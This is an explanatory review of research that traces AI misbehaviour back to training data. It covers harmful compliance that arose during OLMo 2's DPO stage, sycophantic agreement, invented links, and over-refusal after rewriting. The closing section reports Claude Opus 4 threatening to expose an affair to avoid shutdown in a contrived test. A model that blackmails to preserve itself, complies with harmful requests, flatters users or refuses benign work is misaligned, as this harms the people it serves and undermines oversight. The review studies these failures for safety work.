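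### From planted bad advice to unplanned misbehavior

When misbehavior comes from a small dataset built to cause it, influence functions can rank the examples by how much damage they do, and retraining confirms the ranking. This success came under favorable conditions. The investigators already knew which few thousand examples were responsible and what misbehavior to look for, and they could retrain hundreds of times. With real training data, an investigator first has to find the harmful examples among many more harmless ones, and EK-FAC barely beat random removal on Rosser and Lee's mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations.

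The bad advice was also written by a language model, and it's unclear whether human writing can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of the bad characters. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that cause misalignment when strengthened, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. The top documents often involved villains, manipulation and domination. The ranking measures resemblance rather than causal influence, and the documents came from a public collection that may not match the models' private pretraining data.

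Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on documents chosen this way, keeping the human content but cleaning up the text and adding a matching question. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.58 percent, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on them raised its rate to 10.42 percent, with much less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave the same model a rate of 3.96 percent. The subject matter therefore contributes to the effect, but so does either the question-and-answer form or some property of machine-written text, and they couldn't tell which.

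*Concept Influence* includes one test on OASST1, a public dataset of human-written assistant conversations in which 2 to 3 percent of the examples are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of conversation skills from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same skill score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter needs the least compute of the methods and did best here, though some of the improvement could come from training on a twentieth as much data.

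A model with an evil score of 2.3 shows little misbehavior to explain. Goodfire studied a clearer case, in which a model began to comply with harmful requests during ordinary DPO training. Retraining without the examples that a probe flagged significantly reduced the behavior.

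## Harmful compliance that arose by itself in OLMo 2

In April 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a harmful behavior that nobody had planted. During the ordinary DPO stage of its training, OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, began to comply with some harmful requests when they came with an instruction about how to write the answer.

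One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The model refused in all 100 attempts before DPO, but complied in 95 of 100 afterwards. Without the word limit, it refused every time, before and after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri call the extra instruction a distractor.

To measure the behavior, they took 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each was harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply between the two checkpoints, but only when the prompt included a distractor. The rise was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

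### Why open checkpoints and data mattered

Comparing the two checkpoints narrowed the search before any attribution method was used. The SFT checkpoint refused these requests, so the change must have happened during DPO, which left about 378,000 preference pairs to examine instead of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Researchers needed the SFT checkpoint to make this comparison, and the public data and training recipe to repeat the DPO stage with different pairs. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) makes the same case for openness in an account of Goodfire's later work on Olmo 3.

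The institute's own safety tests barely detected the problem. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the models, the 7B model's safety score falls only from 94.6 to 93.7 during DPO, while its average over ten benchmarks rises from 51.4 to 55.9. Xiao and Aranguri noticed the behavior in the LMSYS prompts, many of which happen to end with a word limit or a similar constraint in parentheses.

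The technical report also suggests how the problem got into the data. For each prompt, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The developers used the answer with the highest average rating as the accepted one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. None of the four criteria concerns harm, so a refusal could easily lose to a harmful answer that kept to the word limit. This would also explain why the distractor matters, although no experiment has tested the explanation.

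### Scoring preference pairs by activation differences

Xiao and Aranguri's method represents both the behavior and each training pair as a difference between two answers to the same prompt. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint, averaged over each answer. Let a(y) be the average activation for answer y. The two differences are

behavior vector: b = average of [a(DPO model's answer) − a(SFT model's answer)]

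pair vector: dᵢ = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer)

The score of pair i is the cosine similarity between b and dᵢ, which ranges from −1 to 1.

To build the probe b, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three distractors to each. They sampled answers from both checkpoints, with and without the distractors, and kept the 150 requests that produced harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with a distractor. They then averaged the difference vectors for these requests to get b.

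Suppose the activations had just two directions, one for complying instead of refusing and one for length, and that b = (3, 1). Three imaginary pairs would then score as follows.

| Preference pair | Pair vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer complies, rejected answer refuses | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| The same pair with its labels swapped | (−2, 0) | −0.95 |
| Both comply, and the accepted answer is longer | (0, 2) | 0.32 |

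Subtracting one answer from the other removes most of what they have in common, such as the topic. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so one ranking finds both the pairs that encourage the behavior and those that discourage it. The last row shows a weakness, which is that the DPO model's harmful answers might also differ from refusals in length or tone, and pairs that differ only in those ways would still get a positive score.

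Before ranking any data, the researchers added the probe vector to the SFT model's activations. This made the model comply with many more harmful requests that had a distractor, but hardly changed its answers to those without one. The vector therefore captures something that can produce this particular behavior, but the steering test doesn't show which training pairs caused the behavior.

The score measures resemblance, not influence, although *Concept Influence* derives similar projection scores as rough approximations to an influence function. The top five real pairs all matched the behavior closely, with the accepted answer complying and the rejected one refusing. One prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and most of the others asked for sexual or crude comedy. In the bottom five, the reverse was true, and some of the accepted refusals were excessive, such as declining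 to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show.

### The two rival rankings

The first competing method used an LLM judge. GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the accepted answer's score minus the rejected one's. Because the behavior depends on a formatting instruction, they also tried a version that accounted for instruction-following, but it worked no better.

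The second was LESS, the gradient method that Jiao and colleagues tested on toxic examples. It was designed for SFT, where each training example has one answer, so Xiao and Aranguri had to adapt it to pairs. The DPO loss on a pair is

L = −log σ(β[r(accepted) − r(rejected)])

Here r(y) is how much DPO has raised the log-probability of answer y so far, β is a constant, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When DPO begins, both r terms are zero and σ is ½, so the gradient is

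∇L = −(β/2)[∇log p(accepted) − ∇log p(rejected)]

A training step therefore makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Like the probe, this gradient is a difference between the two answers, but it describes how the parameters would change instead of how the activations differ.

The researchers used the probe's 150 prompts as the query, each with a harmful answer marked as accepted and a harmless one as rejected. They scored each training pair by comparing its gradient with those of the query pairs. To save computation, they took the gradients from several checkpoints of a separate LoRA run on a random 5 percent of the training pairs. The scores therefore reflect this smaller run rather than the actual DPO run, which may have put LESS at a disadvantage.

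### Retraining from the SFT checkpoint

For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the highest-scoring pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the resulting models with one they retrained on the unmodified data. The test prompts came from real users, whereas Grok 4 wrote the prompts used to build the probe.

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in the harmful response rate | Share of the baseline rate remaining |
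|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% | 37% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | 22% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | 16% |

The probe outperformed the LLM judge and LESS when 30,000 pairs, or 8 percent of the data, were removed, but both outperformed it at the smallest removal, 3,000 pairs. The probe is therefore not the best choice for finding the few most damaging pairs, and its advantage comes from pairs further down its ranking.

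As a baseline, the researchers also removed equal numbers of pairs at random. They plot the results but don't state the values. Removing 8 percent of the pairs at random leaves the mix of good and bad pairs almost unchanged, so it should have little effect on the behavior.

Filtering did not noticeably affect scores on GSM8K or on a test of instruction-following. Swapping labels slightly lowered the GSM8K score. According to the appendix, both changes made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, although the main text says that filtering did no harm on that test. The improvement also held for more varied distractors, but the researchers checked this on only ten prompts.

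They identified the four source models by counting how often each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They did this with four rankings: the probe, both versions of the LLM judge, and a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 behavior vectors and keeps the highest similarity. Each ranking gave a different set of four models. The variant's set worked best, so the 84 percent figure appears to be the best of four attempts.

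Dropping four source models also removes far more data than the other changes. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37 percent of pairs, or roughly 140,000, would include an answer from at least one of the four. The right baseline would be to drop four models chosen at random, but the researchers don't describe doing this. Removal by source is still useful, because it is easier for a developer to stop using a model than to inspect 30,000 pairs.

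### What the rankings cost

Scoring the full dataset with the trained probe took about 12 hours on one H100 processor and cost roughly $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the LLM judge cost $500 in fees. Xiao and Aranguri describe the probe as ten times cheaper "once trained", so their comparison excludes the cost of training it.

Building the probe meant sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without distractors, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, while the LLM judge scored only 756,000, two for each pair. At the judge's price per answer, scoring the probe's answers would cost about $2,100, though short refusals would lower this. LESS used the same 150 prompts as the probe, so it needed that work too. For a single investigation, the LLM judge may well have been the cheapest of the three. The probe becomes cheaper when the same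 behavior has to be traced through several datasets.

Checking a ranking can also cost more than producing it. At the price Xiao and Aranguri assume, one DPO run for the similar-sized Olmo 3 model would cost about $715.

### What the retraining tests establish

The probe's scores alone would have shown only that thousands of pairs resembled the behavior. Retraining without those pairs allowed the researchers to make a removal claim: in this model, starting from this SFT checkpoint, the 30,000 pairs as a group caused much of the harmful compliance. DPO itself can't explain the difference between the two models, because the training procedure stayed the same.

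The claim applies only to the 30,000 pairs as a group. Many of them may have contributed nothing, and a smaller set might have achieved the same reduction. Nobody trained a model on these pairs alone to test whether they are enough to cause the harmful compliance.

Swapping the labels is a better remedy than removing the pairs, but it is weaker evidence that the pairs caused the harmful compliance. Removing a pair only stops it from training the model to comply, while swapping its labels also trains the model to refuse. Training on thousands of extra examples that favor refusal would probably reduce harmful compliance even if the original pairs hadn't caused it. Xiao and Aranguri take the 78 percent reduction as a sign that the labels were systematically wrong. The pairs themselves are better evidence for that, since the accepted answer so often complies with a request that a safe model should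 refuse.

Removing the pairs left more than a third of the behavior in place. Some of it may predate DPO, because the rates include any harmful answers that the SFT model already gave. If the SFT model's rate were a tenth of the baseline, for example, removing the pairs would have eliminated 70 percent of the increase that DPO caused, not 63 percent. The rest could come from lower-ranked pairs that train the same behavior, or from pairs unrelated to harm that train the model to follow instructions in general.

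The researchers don't mention repeating the runs with other seeds. Chang, Kuo and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They put 1-billion-parameter models through SFT and DPO based on the OLMo 2 recipe, changing only the order of the examples, and tested them on 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Two models that started from the same pretrained model failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The overall failure rate was less stable, with the order of the examples accounting for an estimated 19 percent of its variation across 150 models, which also differed in their pretraining.

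A large effect like the 63 percent reduction is therefore unlikely to be due to the seed, but small differences between the rankings could be. The results may not hold as well for other models, because in the same experiment the correlation fell to 0.811 when Chang and colleagues changed the pretraining seed but kept the data the same.

### Why mislabeled pairs made this case favorable

This case is more realistic than the planted-data experiments, but attribution was still easy because the harmful behavior was visible in the data. A pair whose accepted answer complied and whose rejected answer refused showed almost the same contrast as the DPO and SFT models. Many of the pairs that resembled the change in behavior therefore also influenced it, so a method that measured only resemblance could succeed. In *Concept Influence*, by contrast, the wrong math answers showed no visible sign of the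 behavior they caused.

Each preference example also comes with two answers to compare, one accepted and one rejected. An SFT example has only one, so an investigator must generate or imagine the alternative. Xiao and Aranguri also knew exactly what behavior they were looking for. They tried to reduce the need for this knowledge by computing a separate behavior vector for each of many random prompts and grouping the prompts and training pairs by similarity. Two of the resulting groups showed a general rise in harmful compliance, but one of these was matched with training pairs in which the accepted answer was a refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. The researchers don't claim that this technique alone would have found the distractor behavior.

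Later work on Olmo 3 suggests that the kind of behavior matters. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examined Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, and found that DPO on it also weakened refusals. In many of the pairs that caused this, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. Changing either the data or the training to correct for these pairs restored the refusals and kept most of the performance gain.

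The same approach worked less well on other behaviors. After DPO, models gave more links to resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. They also began to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics. Goodfire traced both behaviors to groups of preference pairs but could only partly reduce them. A rater may prefer an answer with an invented link because it looks helpful, and such a pair is less obviously mislabeled than one that rewards a harmful answer. Rosser and Lee tried variants of the activation method on ordinary SFT data for Olmo 3, where filtering worked much less well.

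## Ordinary fine-tuning behaviors that survived filtering

Goodfire eliminated most of the harmful compliance that had appeared on its own in OLMo 2 by removing 30,000 preference pairs. Filtering also looked promising for SFT. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported that two Gemini models scored much the same on safety tests after SFT alone as the production versions did after the rest of training. If a model learns its safety-related behavior during SFT, the SFT data is the obvious place to look for the cause.

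Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, studied seven behaviors in Olmo 3. They expected a small share of the SFT data to be responsible for each one. For six of the seven, removing the highest-ranked documents generally worked no better than removing random ones.

### Seven behaviors in a reduced version of Olmo 3

The experiment started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after mid-training but before SFT. To keep retraining affordable, Rosser and Lee used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the SFT data with the same mix of subjects. They then looked for behaviors that were more common after SFT and chose these:

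- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Most of these are habits rather than misbehavior, and the last is usually desirable. But someone who hopes to trace misbehavior in ordinary training data should be able to trace a habit like using bold type.

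They wrote 100 questions for each behavior and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They then ranked all the training documents in four ways:

- *EK-FAC* estimated each document's influence on a set of answers that showed the behavior.
- *A probe* scored documents along a direction that separated answers with a lot of the behavior from answers with none. Olmo 3 32B wrote both kinds of answer.
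- *An activation method*, adapted from Goodfire's, compared how SFT had changed the model's activations on a document with how it had changed them on questions that bring out the behavior.
- *An LLM judge*, Gemini 3 Flash, read each document and scored it from −5 to 5.

For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 10 or 25 percent of documents, retrained from the same mid-trained model, and compared the result with random removal. Refusal was the only behavior that fell clearly more than under random removal, and the probe and the judge worked best for it.

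The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks probably came from a failed training run. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior, so it had apparently not learned to act as an assistant. Measuring only the target behavior would have made this failure look like precise filtering.

Filtering failed most strikingly on the phrase "your feelings are valid". Even with 10 percent of the documents removed, the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Only 50 of the 25,000 documents (about 0.2 percent) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and only 300 (1.2 percent) contain the word "feeling" at all. The 2,500 documents removed could have included all of these several times over.

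Bold type is even easier to find. Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from the training text and retrained, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall. The headings and lists were still there, and they might be enough to prompt a style in which the model already uses bold.

Removing more and more documents according to the judge's ranking reduced one behavior, presenting both sides, but removing documents at random reduced it just as fast.

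With only 100 answers per behavior, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so this experiment could easily have missed small effects. It is unlikely to have missed large ones in six behaviors at once. A more specific weakness is that the judge's instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical agreement. Those are reasonable signs of flattery but poor signs of bold type or a political leaning. Instructions written for each behavior might have produced better rankings.

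### The risky-finance test

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee tested them on their mixture of risky financial tips and harmless conversations, which had caused emergent misalignment. Each method removed 6,000 documents, the number of harmful documents in the mixture.

| Ranking used to remove 6,000 documents | Risky tips left | Harmless documents left | Misaligned answers |
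|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| The true labels | 0 | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked here, so they probably didn't fail on the ordinary behaviors because of a basic fault in the methods. The judge's instructions were the same in both experiments, apart from the description of the behavior.

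EK-FAC left fewer risky tips in the data than the activation method did, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, the difference is about four standard errors, so sampling noise in the answers can't explain it. Either the two training runs differed by chance or the tips EK-FAC left behind were more damaging. The second possibility would be the opposite of what Paulo and colleagues found, since their EK-FAC scores correctly identified the more damaging bad advice. Their more elaborate query may explain the discrepancy.

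The test is also much easier than the main experiment. Risky financial tips differ from ordinary conversations in topic, so a filter that removed everything about money would have done well. The harmful documents made up half the data, and the researchers knew how many there were. Success on this test shows that a method can find a distinct group of documents that causes a behavior, but not that such a group exists for a habit like presenting both sides.

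### Taught by everything, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. One is that SFT teaches the behaviors through faint signals spread over nearly all the data. The other is that the model already had the behaviors before SFT, as part of one or more assistant characters it had learned to imitate. SFT would then only elicit them by making the model act as an assistant more consistently.

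Either way, filtering fails because the remaining documents are enough to produce the behavior. Suppose any 5,000 of the 25,000 documents are enough. Removing the top 25 percent leaves 18,750, so the behavior survives regardless of which documents the method picks. Filtering would fail even if an influence function scored every document correctly, because each one would have almost no effect on its own.

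The researchers lean toward elicitation. Their best evidence, which doesn't depend on any ranking, comes from training the mid-trained model on coding problems alone and, separately, on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviors still appeared. The model trained on coding leaned liberal and presented both sides of questions, although its training data presumably contained little about politics. Bold type and validating feelings were weaker in these models, and refusal did not increase.

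They also looked for the behaviors in the mid-trained model. This model often loses track of the question and, by their measure, gave usable answers just 14.5 percent of the time, so a low score could mean only that it failed to answer. They tried counting only its usable answers, and also tried starting its reasoning with "Okay", as many of its better answers do. For some behaviors this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model, but a sizable gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal.

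In another test, the mid-trained model continued answers from the published fine-tuned model that had been cut off just before the behavior appeared. It usually went on to show the behavior, except when the behavior was validating feelings or refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the start of an answer can itself prompt the behavior. For example, many models might follow one side of a political argument with the other, even if they would never have begun such an answer themselves.

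Elicitation is plausible for Olmo 3 in particular because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text written by AI assistants before SFT starts. Its 100 billion tokens of mid-training data include instructions, worked reasoning, and Tülu 3, an earlier fine-tuning dataset that the developers reused in preparing the SFT data.

To test this, Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments on the model as it was before mid-training. That model almost never gave a usable answer, but after four times as much fine-tuning it acted as an assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors. Filtering worked somewhat better than it had on the mid-trained model, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10 percent of the data. Training only on a narrow subject also reproduced the behaviors less fully. Both changes are expected under the elicitation explanation, since there is less to elicit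 from a model with less exposure to assistants. But mid-training can't be the whole explanation, because most of the behaviors appeared without it.

The coding result doesn't rule out the other explanation. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers in Olmo's SFT data. If a model's general habits leave traces even in its coding solutions, training on those solutions could pass the habits on.

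A behavior can also be hard to filter even if SFT taught it, as with validating feelings. The mid-trained model rarely validated feelings, and training on code produced less of this behavior, but removing the top-ranked documents had no effect on it. Knowing whether a behavior was taught or elicited is therefore not enough to predict whether filtering will work.

Refusal was the exception in nearly every test. Rosser and Lee confirmed that the flagged documents matter by adding them to the coding-only data, which restored refusal. The new model refused more than the model trained on the full sample without its top 10 percent. This is evidence that the flagged documents are enough to produce refusal, at least when combined with coding data, though a comparison run that added an equal number of random documents would have made it more convincing. Refusal may be easier to filter because it depends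 on a specific kind of prompt, a harmful request, which coding problems don't include, whereas a model can learn to sound like an assistant from any answer.

The reduced model limits what these results show about the real Olmo 3. It gave usable answers 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published version. Anything that makes such a model slightly more or less like an assistant will probably move all seven scores together. This could be why targeted and random removal reduced the both-sides behavior at the same rate. Training on the full dataset, without LoRA, might also teach behaviors that a 1 percent sample can only elicit.

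### Sycophancy that no preference pair contained

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from a later stage of Olmo 3's training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly. They challenged each answer with a follow-up message, for example by saying that a textbook gave a different answer. They measured how often a model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such messages.

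DPO raised this rate from 12 to 32 percent, yet the preference data contained nothing resembling the behavior. Only 4 percent of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and in those the accepted answer was the better one. As rated by an LLM judge, accepted answers agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, it was usually the rejected one.

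The cause was which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. When challenged, the larger model gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

Suppose one model, C, writes every accepted answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then

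reward(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write answer y. This reward is high for anything C is more likely to write than R. A student that learns it will therefore move toward C and away from R in general, possibly including on questions that never appeared in the data. By this reasoning, the student's sycophancy should rise with the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates.

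Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 student models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Reversing the labels had a large effect.

| DPO data | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 12% |
| Full dataset | 32% |
| Only the pairs from the two Qwen models | 35% |
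| The same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The researchers built a probe with Goodfire's method and used it to filter out up to 60,000 pairs, twice as many as Goodfire had removed from OLMo 2, but this did not reduce the sycophancy. They also tried the reverse, ranking pairs by how well they matched a system prompt describing sycophancy and training on the top 25,000. This made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs, although the same ranking method did work on a different preference dataset.

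In the experiments, about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so most of the data is unnecessary. This doesn't prove that the signal is spread evenly, because if 1 percent of the pairs were responsible, a large random sample would still contain many of them. The failure of both rankings and the effect of changing the teachers make an even spread much more likely.

The data clearly caused this behavior, though no small group of examples was responsible. A developer could prevent it by drawing the accepted answers from many models, and Blank and colleagues found less sycophancy after training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from a larger pool. Developers would not have found that solution by ranking individual pairs.

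A signal can also be hard to isolate within documents. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, rewrote answers to 5 percent of the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data to teach traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, then tried to suppress each trait during training. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones. Formality, for example, affects almost every word in an answer, so it can't easily be separated from the rest. Other methods worked more consistently, including one that adds a prompt asking for the trait during training so that the model doesn't learn to show it unprompted.

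### Replacing answers instead of dropping them

A direct way to separate the two explanations is to keep the model and prompts fixed and change who wrote the answers. If SFT merely elicits a behavior, the behavior should appear whichever competent teacher writes them. Google DeepMind ran this experiment starting from the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained Gemini on them twice, once with the original answers, written by Olmo's teachers, and once with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured two unwanted behaviors: date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Both persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and mostly disappeared with the original ones. Students of two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also tended to resemble their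 teachers.

The content of the answers mattered for these two behaviors, and becoming an assistant was not enough to produce them. A third behavior, expressing distress when a user keeps saying that an answer is wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher, so behaviors in the same model can evidently have different kinds of cause. Nobody has run the same test on the seven behaviors in Olmo 3.

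The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. They guessed that date confusion came from the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail from the 540 where an answer involved role-play. For each group they tried several mixtures:

- With Gemini's answers on the chosen prompts and Olmo's on all the others, the behavior appeared.
- With Olmo's answers on the chosen prompts and Gemini's on all the others, it did not.
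- With the chosen prompts removed and Gemini's answers on all the others, it remained almost unchanged.

The last two results differ because removing the role-play prompts left no role-play examples in the data, so the model generalized from Gemini's other answers. Replacing Gemini's role-play answers with Olmo's gave the model better examples to follow.

The evidence that role-play in particular causes blackmail is fairly weak. Almost every group of Gemini's answers that the researchers added to Olmo's data increased blackmail, even the answers to only 89 prompts that one of the models had refused. Date confusion was tied more closely to particular data, since only the prompts about dates had more effect than expected from their number.

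Google DeepMind concludes that most attribution methods are unsuitable when any sufficiently large part of the data would produce a behavior. These methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, which is useful when a behavior depends on a few examples.

### Rewriting the examples that influence functions select

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast between removing and replacing examples, but they used influence functions to choose them. Deleting the selected SFT examples or doubling their weight had only weak, inconsistent effects in their four models. Varying the extra weight did not help, nor did changing the number of selected examples from 800 to 3,200 out of 64,000.

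They then kept the selected prompts and replaced the answers with stock sentences that declined to answer. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after they rewrote 1,600 examples. According to the influence scores, the original answers in the "top" examples should make the model decline more often, and those in the "bottom" examples should make it decline less often.

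| Model | No change | Random rewritten | Top rewritten | Bottom rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every case, though only slightly for Gemma's bottom examples. Unlike deletion, rewriting generally had a larger effect when applied to more examples. The increase in declined questions was concentrated on the kinds of unanswerable question used to compute the scores, so the models were not simply declining everything.

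They also rewrote answers in the opposite direction, using sentences such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." This made the models decline unanswerable questions less often, and the effect was again larger than for random examples.

They then repeated both kinds of rewriting with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The next table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. With the original data, the score was 0.841.

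| Change to the examples | Top ("helpful") | Bottom ("harmful") | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Counted double | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

"Helpful" here means only that an example's influence score predicts its original answer will make the model refuse more. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered the model's refusal score by 0.210, and rewriting the helpful ones lowered it by 0.425, about twice as much. The 0.425 drop is too large to be sampling noise, because a score from a few hundred requests has a standard error of only 0.02 or 0.03.

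The model's safety score fell slightly when the helpful examples were counted double and rose when the harmful ones were. Both changes are the opposite of what was expected, but they are small enough to be noise. Deleting examples also gave no sign that the ranking was informative, because deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting either selected group did.

The advantage of selection was largest on HarmBench. On two other sets of harmful requests, rewriting the helpful examples lowered the score by 13 to 16 points more than rewriting random ones. On a fourth set, the two kinds of rewriting had about the same effect, and on a fifth, rewriting random examples had the larger effect. HarmBench was also one of three sources for the requests the researchers used to compute the influence scores, though they kept those requests separate from the test.

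### Why leverage doesn't show what caused the behavior

It would be tempting to conclude that the helpful examples had taught the model to refuse, since changing them did so much damage. But rewriting an example does two things at once. It removes the original answer and adds a new one. In the first-order approximation, with N training examples, the effect is

change in f ≈ (1/N) × (influence of the new answer − influence of the original answer)

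A claim about what caused the behavior can only be about the original answer, because the original model was never trained on the new one.

The HarmBench scores roughly separate the effect of losing the original answers from the effect of adding compliant ones. Deleting the helpful examples lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.825, and putting them back with compliant answers lowered it further to 0.416. The loss of the original answers therefore accounts for 0.016 of the fall, and the new answers account for the other 0.409, or 96 percent. For random examples, the new answers account for 0.175, so training on compliant answers had a much larger effect with the selected prompts.

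The four-number example shows the same difference. Deleting the training example 3 leaves the mean at 3, but replacing it with 11 raises the mean to 5. Rewriting a training example can therefore have a large effect even if the original contributed nothing to the model's present behavior.

Luo and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They write that rewriting does not make the change that an influence score predicts. They use the scores only to decide where to intervene, and they call the result leverage.

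Their data gives another reason to be cautious about causes, because the scores seem to find prompts that are relevant to the behavior, whatever their original answers taught. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked well, and for three of the four models the bottom end was better for teaching a model to decline. Ignoring the sign and picking the examples with the largest scores in either direction worked about as well. If the scores measured how the original answers had shaped the model, the sign should matter a great deal.

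Relevance alone could explain much of EK-FAC's advantage over random examples. Training on a compliant answer to a request for dangerous instructions makes a model unsafe, while training on the same sentence after a math problem has little such effect. The researchers compared EK-FAC with several simpler selection methods, including gradient similarity, TRAK and a probe for unanswerable questions, and EK-FAC had the largest lasting effect. The probe did about as well when they rewrote answers to discourage declining, but worse when they rewrote them to encourage it, probably because many of the examples it selected already declined. They did not test an LLM judge or a text search, either of which could also find relevant prompts.

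A developer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests may only need to know which examples to rewrite, not why the model complied. But rewriting can easily make the model refuse too much. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the helpful examples as refusals, the HarmBench score rose by only 0.018, while the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

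## Why Claude blackmailed: a causal claim about a frontier model

In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and learned that the company was about to shut it down and that the person responsible was having an affair. In 96 percent of runs, according to Fortune (2025), it threatened to expose the affair. A year later, Anthropic traced the behavior to a source in the model's training data. Attribution methods are meant to test claims of this kind.

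### Anthropic's explanation

The explanation appeared in two posts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the experiments, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is a shorter version for general readers. Kutasov and colleagues started with three hypotheses:

- *Bad incentives*: the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless accidentally encouraged this behavior.
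- *Bad generalization*: training for other purposes, such as improving the model's capabilities, had a harmful side effect.
- *Gaps*: safety training didn't teach Claude how to act in such situations, so it fell back on patterns from pretraining.

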